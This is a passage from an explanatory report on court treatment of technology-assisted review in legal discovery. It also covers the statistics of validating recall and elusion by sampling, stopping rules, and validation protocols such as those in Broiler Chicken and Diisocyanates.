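A party that agrees to a review method can lose its freedom to choose another. In *Progressive v. Delaney*, the insurer Progressive had agreed with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), acting as receiver, to run search terms and have people review the results, and a court order recorded the agreement. Soon after starting, Progressive decided that this would take too long and cost too much, and began applying predictive coding to the search results without asking the FDIC or the court. In May 2014, the court rejected the switch and ordered Progressive to produce every document that the search terms had found (K&L Gates, *Court Rejects Unilateral Decision to Apply Predictive Coding to Keyword Search Hits*, 2014). An existing order let Progressive demand the return of any privileged documents.

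Magistrate Judge Leen objected that Progressive had broken the agreement and was unwilling to start over and use the software on the whole collection. In a further opinion that July, she agreed that TAR was far more accurate than human review or keywords, and said she would not hesitate to approve a transparent protocol that both sides had accepted.

Four days later, Magistrate Judge Brown in Tennessee let the tire company Bridgestone make nearly the same change in a case against IBM, acknowledging that he was allowing it to "switch horses in midstream". Bridgestone had offered to show IBM its seed set, including the documents it had marked as not responsive, and Brown expected "full openness". Progressive had told its opponent nothing until the review was under way, which probably explains much of the difference between the two rulings.

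Teva, a drug company, broke a protocol in 2020 and did better than Progressive. It was defending lawsuits over blood-pressure drugs, including valsartan, and had negotiated with the plaintiffs for about a year over search terms and whose files to search. According to JD Supra, the court narrowed the search terms at the end of June, over the plaintiffs' objection, and two weeks later Teva announced it would use TAR. The plaintiffs protested that they would have negotiated differently had they known. Teva wanted permission to leave unread the documents its software predicted were not responsive, or else to make the plaintiffs pay for reading them. The District of New Jersey (2020) noted that Teva admitted some of those documents were arguably relevant, though it questioned their importance.

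In *In re Valsartan, Losartan, and Irbesartan Prods. Liab. Litig.* (2020), the court held that Teva had violated the protocol and blamed the dispute on the failure to "meaningfully and timely meet, confer and collaborate". But the judge also wrote, "We are past the time when parties and courts view TAR as an outlier." According to K&L Gates, the court still let Teva use TAR, on terms the two sides had negotiated but never finalized, because manual review would cost too much and take too long.

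*Progressive* and *Valsartan* are only two cases, and the nearly finished agreement in *Valsartan* gave the New Jersey judge an easy compromise. But he treated TAR as the practical way to complete a large review, while the court in *Progressive* had made the insurer hand over every document its keyword search found.

### Ireland, England and Australia

Peck noted in *Hyles* that judicial approval of TAR had "gone international". The High Court of Ireland allowed it in *Irish Bank Resolution Corporation v. Quinn* in 2015, over the Quinns' objections, and an appeal court upheld the decision. In England, the High Court approved predictive coding for about three million documents in *Pyrrho v. MWB* in February 2016, after the parties had agreed to use it. A few months later, in *Brown v. BCA Trading*, the court approved it over one side's objection, partly because it was expected to cost about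 half as much as the keyword search that side wanted.

England has since gone further than American courts in encouraging TAR. Practice Direction 57AD, which governs disclosure (the English term for discovery) in the Business and Property Courts, requires the parties to discuss using it. If they decide against it, they must explain why, particularly when they expect to review more than 50,000 documents, whereas New York City did not have to justify its preference for keywords to that extent.

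In Australia, the Supreme Court of Victoria approved TAR in *McConnell Dowell v. Santam* in December 2016. The case involved about 1.4 million documents, which would have taken one person about 583 working weeks to read at one minute each. The court's January 2017 practice note describes TAR as an ordinarily acceptable method in larger cases and lets judges order it without the parties' consent.

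British judges have been more cautious about newer AI. In December 2025, the UK Competition Appeal Tribunal declined to require or forbid AI-assisted review in *Gormsen v. Meta*. According to ComplexDiscovery, citing the law firm Burges Salmon, the tribunal considered the technology neither experimental nor generally inappropriate where it supplements human review under rigorous checks, but doubted that language models could handle a case of that complexity. LinkedIn's plan went beyond supplementing human review, since AI would make the final decision on each document.

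### Influence without precedent

Almost all of the American decisions come from trial courts, many from magistrate judges, and do not bind other courts. Discovery rulings seldom reach an appeals court, because a party normally has to wait until the case ends to appeal, and most cases settle first. So no higher court ever told the others that TAR was acceptable.

Judges and lawyers relied on each other's work in place of binding authority. Landow's lawyers attached Peck's opinion to their motion within seven weeks of its publication. In 2016, ComplexDiscovery published a commentary on *Hyles* that claimed, with some exaggeration, that nearly every judgment and textbook on the subject in the common law world cited Peck's opinions. Peck also relied on his own earlier rulings, and judges could quote a principle from the Sedona Conference.

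Some of the people who had tried the software also wrote the guidance. In 2013, Gricks and Karl Schieneman, the consultant on the Landow review, published an article on how TAR fits with Rule 26(g). Grossman and Cormack replied in the same journal, and Peck cited their reply in *Rio Tinto*. This small group influenced a large change in practice, and several of its members had a professional interest in the software.

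### Why parties were slower than judges

There appears to be no sound count of how many lawsuits now involve TAR. Courts usually learn which search method a party used only if the parties argue about it or ask a judge to approve an agreement. Reported cases therefore show what judges will allow, but they are a poor guide to ordinary practice. Peck called permission settled law in 2015, but a year later he still thought TAR was not common enough to make refusing it unreasonable.

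Lawyers had reasons to hold back besides the early lack of a court decision. *TAR 2.0… Show Me What Ya Got*, a 2025 blog post by the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, says that most parties stayed with manual review at first, except for "a handful of trailblazers". Some distrusted the technology, and some feared setting a bad precedent. Others worried about revealing attorney work product, the protected material that lawyers prepare for a case, because the documents lawyers choose for training and the way they code them can show how they see the dispute.

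TAR did not always save money either. Some vendors charged more for it than for keyword searching, and a party with salaried reviewers or few documents had less to save. A party that had already spent a million dollars on keywords would save little by starting again. A judge would probably approve the use of TAR, but a party that announced its plan to use it might still have to pay its lawyers to argue about the seed set, the search terms and the testing. Parties that quietly used keywords often avoided those arguments.

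## What a random sample can and cannot prove

The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* said that MSL's samples of 2,399 emails were too small for a useful estimate of recall, and they had a point. With a sample of that size, the estimated share of rejected emails that are responsive is accurate to within a fraction of a percentage point, but the recall calculated from it can easily be off by ten points.

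### Where 2,399 comes from

Suppose a share p of a collection is responsive, and someone draws n documents at random and counts the responsive ones. The share in the sample will usually differ a little from p. Over many samples, these differences have a standard deviation of about √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of them are smaller than 1.96 standard deviations. That distance is the margin of error, e. Solving for n gives the sample size:

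n = z²p(1 − p)/e²

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. Nobody knows p in advance, so the usual practice is to assume the worst case, p = 0.5, where p(1 − p) is largest. For a margin of two percentage points, n is 1.96² × 0.25/0.02², or 2,401.

The formula assumes an infinitely large collection. For a collection of N documents, the corrected sample size is n/(1 + (n − 1)/N), which comes to 2,399 for three million documents and 2,223 for 30,000 at the same margin of error. The two sizes are close because precision depends far more on how many documents people read than on what fraction of the collection they read.

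A 95% confidence level describes how reliable the sampling method is, not the share of responsive documents that the search found. If someone drew many samples in the same way and calculated a range from each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. A search that found only one responsive document in ten could also be measured with 95% confidence, and its estimated recall would be about 10%.

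A two-point margin is also of little use when responsive documents are rare. Suppose MSL's sample of the whole collection contains 36 responsive documents, or 1.5%, the share the firm reportedly estimated. Two points either way would give a range from -0.5%, which is impossible, to 3.5%. The real margin is smaller because 1.5% is so far from 50%, and an exact calculation gives a range of about 1.05% to 2.08%. In three million documents, the estimate would be 45,000 responsive documents, with a range of about 31,500 to 62,300.

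Some reviewers use such an estimate as a target and stop when they have found that many documents, or an agreed fraction of them. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, call this the countdown method and consider it seriously flawed. If the review finds 36,000 responsive documents, its recall appears to be 80%, but the sample is consistent with anything from 58% to an impossible 114%. If the estimate is too high, reviewers may go through the whole collection without reaching their target.

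### From the rejected documents to recall

Sampling the null set, the documents that the process set aside, gives a more direct measurement. Suppose the software marks 40,000 of three million documents as responsive, and lawyers read all 40,000 and agree that 36,000 are responsive. The null set is the other 2,960,000 documents. The lawyers read a random sample of 2,399 of these and find 12 responsive ones.

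Elusion is 12/2,399, or 0.5%. If the same share holds throughout the null set, the process missed about 14,800 documents. Recall is 36,000/(36,000 + 14,800), or about 71%.

Each of the 12 documents stands for about 1,234 others, so a few more or fewer in the sample would change the estimate considerably. An exact calculation puts elusion between 0.26% and 0.87% at 95% confidence, or between 7,700 and 25,800 missed documents. Recall is therefore between about 58% and 82%.

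At the same elusion rate, the sample of 16,555 documents that the *Da Silva Moore* plaintiffs wanted would contain about 83 responsive ones, and the range for recall would narrow to between 66% and 75%. That is a much better measurement, but it still would not show whether recall was above or below 70%.

Suppose the lawyers find no responsive documents in their 2,399. At 95% confidence, the null set could still hold about 3,700 responsive documents and recall could be as low as 91%, even though the sample's point estimates are zero elusion and 100% recall. If a share q of the null set is responsive, the probability of drawing none is (1 − q)^2,399, which falls to 5% only when q reaches about 0.125%. This is a one-sided limit, so the whole 5% chance of error is on one side, while the ranges above put 2.5% on each side. By the rule of three, a statistical shortcut for such cases, the upper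 limit on q after n draws without a hit is about 3/n.

The calculation is harder if nobody reads everything the software marked as responsive, as in LinkedIn's plan to let a language model make the final decision, because the number of responsive documents found is then also an estimate. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) works through an example with 100,000 sentences, of which a filter selects 30,000. People read 500 of the selected sentences and find 100 relevant, then read 300 of the rejected ones and find none. The simple estimate is 6,000 found, none missed and 100% recall. But the filter might have found as few as 4,983 and missed as many as 853, so the samples show only that recall is at least 85.3%, at 95% confidence. If one of the 300 rejected sentences had been relevant, the upper limit on missed sentences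 would rise to 1,287, and the lower limit on recall would fall to about 79%.

### Why a low elusion rate can mislead

Two searches can have the same elusion rate and very different recall. The two reviews below each cover a million documents and have an elusion rate of 3%, which one court set as the maximum in an order.

| | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Documents marked responsive | 100,000 | 20,000 |
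| Responsive documents found | 80,000 | 16,000 |
| Size of the null set | 900,000 | 980,000 |
| Responsive documents missed (3%) | 27,000 | 29,400 |
| Recall | 75% | 35% |

Both reviews also have the same precision, 80%, but the first requesting party gets three quarters of what it asked for and the second gets about a third.

Elusion can mislead because it measures missed documents as a share of the null set, most of which is irrelevant. If the second company added a million cafeteria menus to its collection and the software correctly rejected them all, elusion would fall to 1.5%, but recall would still be 35%. A responding party can therefore improve its elusion rate by collecting more irrelevant documents. To judge completeness, the other side also needs the size of the null set and the number of responsive documents found.

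Culling causes a related problem, because a sample gives no information about documents outside the set it came from. Suppose search terms narrow the collection first, as in *Livingston*. The terms keep 60% of the responsive documents, and the review then finds 80% of those. A sample of the unread documents that matched the terms will show 80% recall, but the whole process found only 48% of the responsive documents. To show this, the sample would also have to include documents that contain none of the search terms.

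### How many labels it takes to rule out missed documents

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that a responding party can't make up for leaving the rejected documents unread by checking the selected ones very carefully. Two collections could be identical except that the rejected documents are all irrelevant in one and all responsive in the other. Someone who reads only the selected documents will see the same thing in both collections, and so has to give the same answer. To be safe in both cases, that answer has to allow for the possibility that every rejected document is responsive.

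Lawyers often defend a production by pointing to the quality of what they produced. High precision, careful second checks and thorough privilege review are evidence about the selected documents, but they don't put an upper bound on how many documents the search missed.

The number of rejected documents people must read depends on how many misses they want to rule out. If the null set contains m responsive documents and people read a random fraction f of it, the chance that they see none of them is at most (1 − f)^m. Setting this bound to 5% gives f = 1 − 0.05^(1/m). For the null set of 2,960,000 documents, at MSL's estimate of $5 a document, the results are as follows:

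| Number of missed documents to rule out | Documents to read, all of them non-responsive | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | about 8,900 | $44,000 |
| 100 or more | about 87,000 | $437,000 |
| Even one | about 2.8 million | $14 million |

These are best-case figures, because the test fails if the sample contains even one responsive document. If elusion were 0.5%, a sample of 8,900 would contain about 44 responsive documents, and no valid test could show that the process had missed fewer than 1,000.

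A cleverer method cannot do much better. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that when no responsive documents are missing, a test requires reading at least (1 − β − δ)N₀/m rejected documents on average. N₀ is the size of the null set, δ is the permitted chance of passing a null set with m or more missed documents, and β is the permitted chance of failing a null set with none. The reason is that if m randomly chosen documents in a clean null set were made responsive, a test that involves reading T documents would have at most an mT/N₀ chance of finding any of them. If it found none, the documents read would be the same as in the clean null set, so the test would usually pass a set it should fail, and only reading more documents would make that error unlikely.

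If δ is 5% and the test always passes a clean null set, ruling out m = 1,000 misses takes a minimum of about 2,800 documents, and ruling out m = 100 takes about 28,000. A simple random sample takes about three times as many, so a more efficient method may be possible. But ruling out a tenth as many misses will always take roughly ten times as much reading.

The theorem applies even to tests that choose each document based on the previous ones. Software can rank the null set, and the documents just below the cutoff are surely the most likely misses, so looking there first is sensible and will often find missed documents quickly. But if nothing turns up, the result depends on trusting the ranking, which the test was supposed to check. A reasonable compromise is to divide the null set into groups by score and sample more heavily from those most likely to contain misses, as long as every group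 gets some of the sample.

Random sampling is nearly useless for finding a single important email, such as the "smoking gun" that Peck had in mind. Any particular rejected email had about a 1 in 1,200 chance of being in MSL's final sample.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Lawyers often report recall with a plus-or-minus figure from the normal approximation, the bell-curve method behind the sample size of 2,399. This method works well for common outcomes in large samples but can fail badly when the sample contains few responsive documents. If the sample contains none, the formula for elusion gives a margin of error of zero.

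Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, simulated thousands of searches to see how often such ranges contain the true recall. In simulations that imitated electronic discovery, with large collections and few responsive documents, ranges meant to contain it 95% of the time did so only about 86% of the time on average. They did far worse in some situations, and a lawyer can't tell from the sample whether their case is one of those.

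Webber also found that the estimate can be too high. In one example, a search retrieves 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000, so true recall is 25%. People then check 100 of the retrieved documents and 100 of the rejected ones. The estimated recall averages 31%, because finding too few relevant documents in the rejected sample raises the estimate more than finding too many lowers it. That sample should contain about three relevant documents but often contains one or five. If the 1,000 is treated as known, finding one implies a recall of 50%, which is 25 points too high, while finding five implies about 17%, which is only eight points too low.

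A party that tests its own search has a reason to keep the sample small, as Webber points out. If 0.5% of the rejected documents are responsive (an elusion of 0.5%), a sample of 100 will contain no responsive ones about 60% of the time, and the party can then report an estimated recall of 100%. Reporting a range for recall would show how unreliable that estimate is, because the lower end would be very low.

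Webber's preferred method starts with a weak assumption about how many relevant documents are on each side of the cutoff and updates it with the sample. A computer then generates many plausible pairs of totals, calculates recall for each pair, and reports the middle 95% of the results. In the discovery simulations, these ranges contained the true recall 95% of the time but averaged 28 percentage points wide.

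Webber recalculated the results of the 2009 TREC exercise, which Grossman and Cormack used to compare assisted and manual review. For the Waterloo team's 77.8% recall on the "prepay" request, Webber's range is 45% to 93%, while the normal approximation gives 49% to 107%. For the team's 86.5% recall on financial forecasts, Webber's range is 62% to 88%, much wider than the normal approximation's 83% to 90%. With ranges this wide, the individual recall figures in Grossman and Cormack's comparison deserve little weight.

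More recent studies have the same problem. The recall figures in the Redgrave study depend only on the 73 responsive documents in its sample. Cormack and Grossman give 95% ranges for recall of 77.9% to 94.2% for the language model and 52.3% to 75.3% for the active-learning review. Many discovery samples would contain fewer than 73 responsive documents. Cormack and Grossman put the median prevalence of the 2009 TREC requests at 0.6%, and at that rate a sample of 1,000 would contain about six.

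### Mistakes by the people who read the sample

All these ranges allow for bad luck in drawing the sample, but they assume that people label it correctly. In the worked example, the lawyers marked 12 of 2,399 rejected documents as responsive. If they wrongly mark one irrelevant document in 200 as responsive, they would report about 12 even if the null set contained no responsive documents. If they instead overlook a third of the responsive documents, as the contract lawyers in the Redgrave study did by the expert's standard, the sample contained 18. The process would then have missed about 22,200 documents, and recall would be 62% instead of 71%.

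The count of 12 doesn't show which mistake happened. Having a senior lawyer recheck only those 12 takes a few minutes, but it can only remove documents from the count, so it can raise estimated recall but not lower it. Any overlooked documents are among the other 2,387, and finding them means reading those again. A fair check has to include at least a random selection of the 2,387, and the person checking should not know how anyone labeled the documents before.

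Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari correct for responsive documents that reviewers overlook by dividing the upper limit on elusion by the minimum share that reviewers are known to recognize. If reviewers find no responsive documents in the sample of 2,399 but would recognize at least two thirds of any present, the limit on missed documents rises from 3,700 to about 5,500. Documents wrongly marked responsive in the sample only make this limit more cautious, but such errors among the 36,000 accepted documents would make the search look more successful than it was by inflating recall.

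The correction also requires the minimum share to hold for every kind of document, which is hard to meet. In the plant closure example, one email said that the board "wants Dayton dark by June". If the lawyers who trained the software didn't understand that phrase, the software would probably learn to reject such emails. If the same lawyers then read the sample, they would reject them again. The share they recognize would be zero for that kind of email, so no correction would be possible. A larger sample wouldn't help, because it would only contain more emails that the lawyers misread.

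Even one expert is not entirely consistent. Cormack and Grossman cite an earlier experiment in which a state archivist judged the same records twice. Of the records he put in a category at least once, he put between 60% and 81% there both times, depending on the category. A party could also improve its score by choosing a reader who interprets the request the same way as its reviewers. That might be proper if the reader is the lawyer responsible for the case, but a figure such as "80% recall" is still incomplete without stating whose judgment it was measured against.

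### Deciding when to stop

In continuous active learning, people read down a ranking that changes as they go, so somebody has to decide when to stop. Lewis and colleagues divide stopping rules into two kinds. Heuristic rules rely on patterns that usually hold. For example, a team might stop when a batch contains few responsive documents. Certification rules use a random sample to support a statistical claim about recall.

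Many rules of the second kind do not work as promised because they test repeatedly. Under one common rule, people code a random sample of the collection before the review starts. After each batch, the software calculates what share of the sample's responsive documents the reviewers have reached, and the review stops the first time that share meets the target. Each estimate of recall may be unbiased on its own, but the estimates fluctuate, and stopping at the first one that meets the target makes it more likely that the estimate is too high.

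Lewis and colleagues show this with a simple case in which every document is relevant and the target is 50% recall. If the sample has ten documents, the review stops when it reaches the fifth sampled document. Ten random documents divide a long ranking into 11 stretches of equal average length, and the fifth comes at the end of the fifth stretch. On average, the review stops at a recall of 5/11, or about 45%, even though it has found exactly 50% of the sample. A larger sample narrows the gap but doesn't eliminate it.

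Another popular approach is to review until the yield is low and then draw a sample from the unread documents. If the sample contains no responsive documents, the review ends. If it contains any, the team adds them to the training data, reviews more documents and draws another sample. A sample of 299 with no responsive documents is enough to show, at 95% confidence, that elusion is below 1%. But if elusion is actually 1%, a sample of that size will still pass about 5% of the time. The chance of at least one pass is 23% over five tests and 40% over ten. In a real review, the extra work between tests should lower elusion, so the risk is smaller. Even so, the team can't report the final test as if it were the only one.

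The remedy is to settle the rule and the process before anyone looks at the test labels. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari allow a team to use a failed test to improve the search, but the next test then needs fresh labels or a method designed from the start for several tests. Ahmadia and colleagues likewise advise lawyers to define what counts as complete before the review begins, though they don't think the standard should always be a fixed recall target.

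Lewis and colleagues provide a valid rule for a single sample. People code a random sample in advance, and the review continues until it has reached a set number of the sample's responsive documents. Suppose the target is 80% recall and the sample contains 14 responsive documents. If recall were still below 80%, the chance that the review had already reached all 14 would be less than 0.8^14, or 4.4%. Stopping at the fourteenth therefore gives at least 95% confidence that recall has reached 80%. With a larger sample, the review can stop before reaching all of the sample's responsive documents. The last column below assumes that 1.5% of the collection is responsive.

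| Responsive documents in the sample | Number the review must reach | Share | Random documents to code first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% | about 930 |
| 30 | 28 | 93% | about 2,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 90% | about 3,300 |
| 158 | 135 | 85% | about 10,500 |
| 457 | 380 | 83% | about 30,500 |

The smallest sample, with 14 responsive documents, often makes the whole review more expensive, because the last of the 14 may be very far down the ranking and people have to read everything above it. In one of Lewis and colleagues' test collections, the worst total cost in 100 trials was 14 times higher with 14 responsive documents in the sample than with 30. A single coding mistake could have the same effect, because if one of the 14 is actually irrelevant, the software would probably rank it near the bottom.

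A party that reads too far also hands over more documents than necessary. Lewis and colleagues remark that a party that would like to produce nothing, but must produce 80% of the relevant documents, is no happier producing 90%. The requesting party would receive more documents and so might reasonably prefer the small sample.

Newer methods use past reviews to learn when to stop. In *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method*, Bin-Hezam and Stevenson (2025) trained a neural network to decide after each batch of documents whether to stop. The network uses the share of relevant documents in the batches people have read, a classifier's estimates for the batches they haven't, and the recall target. In training, it is rewarded for continuing up to the target and penalized for going past it. Designers can adjust the rewards to reduce the risk of stopping too early or to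 save more review work.

The network did well against established methods on six sets of test collections. Its decision comes with no confidence level for the collection at hand, though, and for a court that is the important difference. The legal part of the evidence was also thin, with two requests for training and two for testing, all on Enron emails. Lawyers could still use such a method to decide when to stop reviewing, and then draw a fresh sample to measure the result.

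### Whether the missing documents matter

Recall counts every responsive document equally, but a party may not care about the fortieth copy of a weekly report. In *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) drop the recall target and treat reading as a way to make a better decision. Under their rule, review continues only if the chance that the next document provides decisive evidence, multiplied by the value of knowing the truth, exceeds the cost of reading it. If knowing the truth is worth $50,000 and reading a document costs $5, a 1 in 5,000 chance of decisive evidence is worth $10, so review continues. If the chance falls to 1 in 20,000, it is worth $2.50, so review stops.

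Researchers have tested whether a search can stop once it has found enough evidence to answer the question. They tried this on patent searches, where one earlier invention can be enough, and on medical reviews, where evidence builds up study by study. In *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) asked how much of the medical evidence a reader needs to decide whether a diagnostic test is accurate enough. One of their rules stops the review when the required accuracy falls outside the margin of error around the test's estimated accuracy. Across 135 questions about how well tests detect disease, this rule led to the same decision as the full evidence 93% of the time, after finding an average of 42% of the relevant studies.

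This resembles the proportionality test, but the medical result doesn't easily apply to a lawsuit. Studies of a diagnostic test all estimate the same number, so later ones mostly confirm earlier ones, whereas one email can contradict a thousand others. Discovery also involves a conflict of interest. In a medical review, the people who pay for the reading want the right answer. In discovery, the responding party pays the $5 for the reading, but the decisive document may be worth $50,000 to its opponent, so the responding party has a financial reason to stop at once.

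In *FOMO*, Roitblat (2021) argues that the missing documents seldom contain anything new. Suppose a search finds 100,000 responsive documents and misses 25,000, for a recall of 80%. A topic that appears in about one of every 33,000 responsive documents has a 5% chance of being absent from the documents found and a 53% chance of appearing at least once among those missed. The chance that the topic appears only in the missed documents is therefore about 2.6%. At 60% recall, it is still only 4.3%.

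He then tested this on 1,676 short statements expressing prejudice, which a program had sorted into 100 topics by their words. A classifier found 81% of the statements and missed 318, but the ones it found covered all 100 topics. The test was fairly easy to pass, because even the rarest topic had about four statements, and a classifier that missed statements at random would have had only about a 0.1% chance of missing all four.

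Roitblat is probably right about broad subjects, since people at a company that is closing a plant will write about it in hundreds of emails. But his calculation assumes that the missed documents are like the ones found, and software tends to miss documents because they use different words. The calculation also covers only one topic of one frequency. At 80% recall, a fact that appears in a single responsive document has a one in five chance of being missed, even if the misses are random.

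## The validation protocols courts adopted, and where validation failed

MSL's protocol in *Da Silva Moore* required its lawyers to read a sample of discarded emails but did not specify what would happen if they found relevant ones. Later protocols are more specific. The Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer, Second Edition* (2023) notes that since the first edition in 2017, judges have dealt with more complex disputes about TAR methods, metrics and validation (the testing of a review's results).

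### The *Broiler Chicken* protocol

In 2026, lawyers were still copying one of these protocols, from *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a case against chicken producers. Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert's order required each party to test its review once it believed it had found substantially all the responsive documents (Gilbert, 2018). Maura Grossman, who co-wrote the studies comparing assisted and manual review, signed the order as special master, an outsider whom a court appoints to handle part of a case.

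The order covered manual review as well as TAR. A party that used no TAR had to check 2,500 of the documents its reviewers had rejected. Landow's lawyers had said in 2012 that nobody ever required such a test.

A party that used TAR draws random samples of 500 documents that the review marked responsive, 500 that a person read and marked nonresponsive, and 2,000 that nobody read because the software excluded them. It mixes the 3,000 documents and gives them to a lawyer who knows the case. The lawyer codes each one without seeing which sample it came from or how it was coded before. The lawyer may be someone who worked on the original review.

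The calculation relies on this lawyer's decisions. Suppose a review covered a million documents, with these results:

| Group | Documents | Sample | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 60,000 | 500 | 450 | 54,000 |
| Read and rejected | 140,000 | 500 | 25 | 7,000 |
| Never read | 800,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 8,000 |

Estimated recall is 54,000 out of 69,000, or 78%. If the party had sampled only the unread documents and trusted its reviewers on the rest, it would have reported 60,000 out of 68,000, or 88%. The blind check subtracts 6,000 documents that the reviewers wrongly accepted from both numbers, and adds 7,000 that they wrongly rejected to the second. The order does not require a margin of error, which in this example would be about five points either way.

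Gilbert's order treats the recall estimate as evidence of whether a review was adequate, but sets no minimum. An estimate of 70% to 80% is "consistent with, but not the sole indicator of," an adequate review, and a lower one does not necessarily mean the review was inadequate. The content of the missed documents also matters. The responding party must therefore hand over every responsive, non-privileged document in the sample that it had not already produced or identified for production. In the example, that would be up to 45 documents, which would give the other side some idea of what is in the 15,000 that the review missed.

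The two sides then discuss whether those documents contain anything new and important or only repeat what the requesting party already has. If the rejected and unread groups still hold a substantial number of responsive documents that are neither marginal nor duplicates, the review continues and the party repeats the test. In *Broiler Chicken*, Grossman would settle any disagreement, and the parties could ask the court to review her decision.

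The protocol addresses much of what the *Da Silva Moore* plaintiffs had complained about by setting out in advance what the parties must measure and who decides if they disagree. The responding party still has some control. Blind coding prevents its lawyer from being stricter with one group of documents than another, but the lawyer may still read the requests as narrowly as the party's reviewers did.

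### Other versions of the test

The court in *Rio Tinto* adopted a validation protocol in September 2015. Ahmadia and colleagues describe its purpose as determining whether each mining company's document production was adequate. In *BCBSM v. Walgreen* (2023), an Illinois federal court provided a worksheet for estimating how many responsive documents a review had found and missed, and how important those documents were. The worksheet was also supposed to "suggest the source of any inadequacy".

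That last purpose is a good reason to sample several groups separately. In the worked example, reviewers' mistakes account for 7,000 of the missed documents and the software's ranking for 8,000. Reading further down the ranking may recover some of the 8,000, but the party will not find the 7,000 unless somebody reads them again.

A recent version uses smaller samples. In an antitrust case against the healthcare company Zelis and five large insurers, the two sides agreed on a TAR protocol and in July 2026 asked a Massachusetts federal court to approve it. The protocol, attached to their *Joint Progress Report* (2026), would require a party to sample 400 accepted documents, 400 rejected ones and 1,200 unread ones. With the same shares of responsive documents as in the worked example, reading a third less would increase the margin of error only from about five points to about six.

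The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, and IEEE, a professional association of engineers, wrote the *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023) for parties to adapt. The protocol attributes much of the fighting over TAR to a lack of trust. A responding party that wants to save money with TAR ends up defending positions that nobody would question if it used another method, while a requesting party that only wants some evidence that the software worked faces suspicion and delay. As a remedy, the protocol calls for evidence about the results, gathered in the same way for manual and software-assisted reviews.

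Their protocol has separate tests for the review and for the documents that a party removed beforehand using search terms or metadata, such as a document's date. Gilbert's order has no such test for search terms. It starts with the documents left after culling and "assumes that the completeness or adequacy of the Collection has already been established".

### What the search terms left behind

A test that starts after culling measures only part of the search. If search terms catch 70% of the responsive documents and the classifier catches 80% of those, the test measures 80% recall, but recall for the whole process, called end-to-end recall, is 56%.

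Gilbert gave the parties two rounds to propose and dispute search terms, and let the requesting party propose a few employees whose email would go to the software without any keyword filter. But negotiation does not produce an estimate of how many relevant documents the terms missed.

In 2013, the judge in *Biomet* let the company use predictive coding on only the documents its keyword search had found. A party that narrows its documents this way can still sample the ones it excluded. In *Lynevych v. Mercedes-Benz USA, LLC* (2020), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, the defendants were searching by keyword and said they had agreed to three kinds of validation, including tests of documents that matched no search term.

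The fullest ruling on this question is Francis (2021), in *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation*. James Francis, a retired judge, wrote it as special master for a Pennsylvania federal court. The plaintiffs accused chemical companies of restricting the supply of ingredients for polyurethane foam to raise prices. The companies had collected more than 10 million documents. Both sides accepted that search terms would come first, but they disagreed about which terms to use and what to test afterward.

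The companies planned to estimate how many of the documents matching the search terms were responsive, stop after finding 70% of that number, and then sample the matching documents left unread. The plaintiffs wanted four samples totaling 5,000 documents. Three would come from the same groups as in *Broiler Chicken*, and the fourth would be 1,500 documents that the search terms had excluded.

Francis called it "plainly unreasonable" to calculate recall for the software stage alone. In an example he took from Grossman, the plaintiffs' expert, a company collects a million documents, 100,000 of them responsive. Its search terms keep 400,000 documents, including 70,000 responsive ones, and the software-assisted review finds 49,000 of those. The company reports 70% recall, although it has found only 49% of the responsive documents it collected.

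Nobody had measured how much the companies' search terms missed, which was part of Francis's complaint. The companies' terms matched between 29% and 55% of their documents, depending on the company, and the plaintiffs' terms matched between 67% and 87%. The companies called the longer lists too burdensome, but they had not systematically tested whether their own terms missed responsive documents. They wanted, for instance, to count the phrase "in person" only if a competitor's name also appeared. As a hypothetical example of what this would miss, Francis pointed out that an employee planning an illegal meeting might well write that they were seeing "Joe".

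Francis was also not persuaded by the companies' concern that they would have to review every email about lunch prices, because the software would rank such emails near the bottom and nobody would have to read them. His reasoning weakens the usual argument for culling before TAR but does not eliminate it. The companies' vendors said that a larger collection costs more to store and that software takes longer to train when responsive documents are rare. Francis accepted both points but said the companies had not calculated the extra cost.

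Sampling the culled documents may also give only a rough estimate of what the search terms missed. If the terms remove a million documents, each responsive document in a sample of 1,500 represents about 670 documents. But leaving the culled documents out of the calculation means assuming that the search terms missed nothing, which is almost certainly wrong. Even end-to-end recall covers only the documents a party collected, not those of employees whose files were never searched.

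Francis also thought it unreasonable that the companies' plan made no use of what reviewers found in the last batches they read. With continuous active learning, those batches are the best available guide to what comes next in the ranking. If they contain only minor documents, there is little reason to go on, but if they contain important ones, the reviewers should continue.

He rejected the companies' plan but did not impose the plaintiffs', because the companies were still free to choose another reasonable method. In January 2022, according to the law firm Sidley, Francis refused to reopen the argument about search terms. The companies could use the terms they had chosen, subject to a test of both the terms and the software. By October, the parties were disputing when the companies could stop their review. eDiscovery Today's *Special Master Recommends that Defendants Ordered to Resume TAR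 Process* (2022) reports that Francis recommended making the companies resume it, with a threshold of 10% responsive documents and allowance for how significant those documents were.

A threshold like that is easy to apply, but choosing it is partly a decision about cost. When one document in ten is still responsive, finding the next responsive one costs about $50 at MSL's estimate of $5 per document. Whether that is too much depends on what the documents say and how much is at stake.

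The scope of the test came up again in April 2025, in lawsuits over insulin prices. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) reports that one defendant, Express Scripts, planned to exclude documents that had gone through quality control from its validation sample. Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh was concerned that this would make the recall figure "opaque and potentially unreliable" and ordered the *Broiler Chicken* test with a sample from all the documents subject to TAR.

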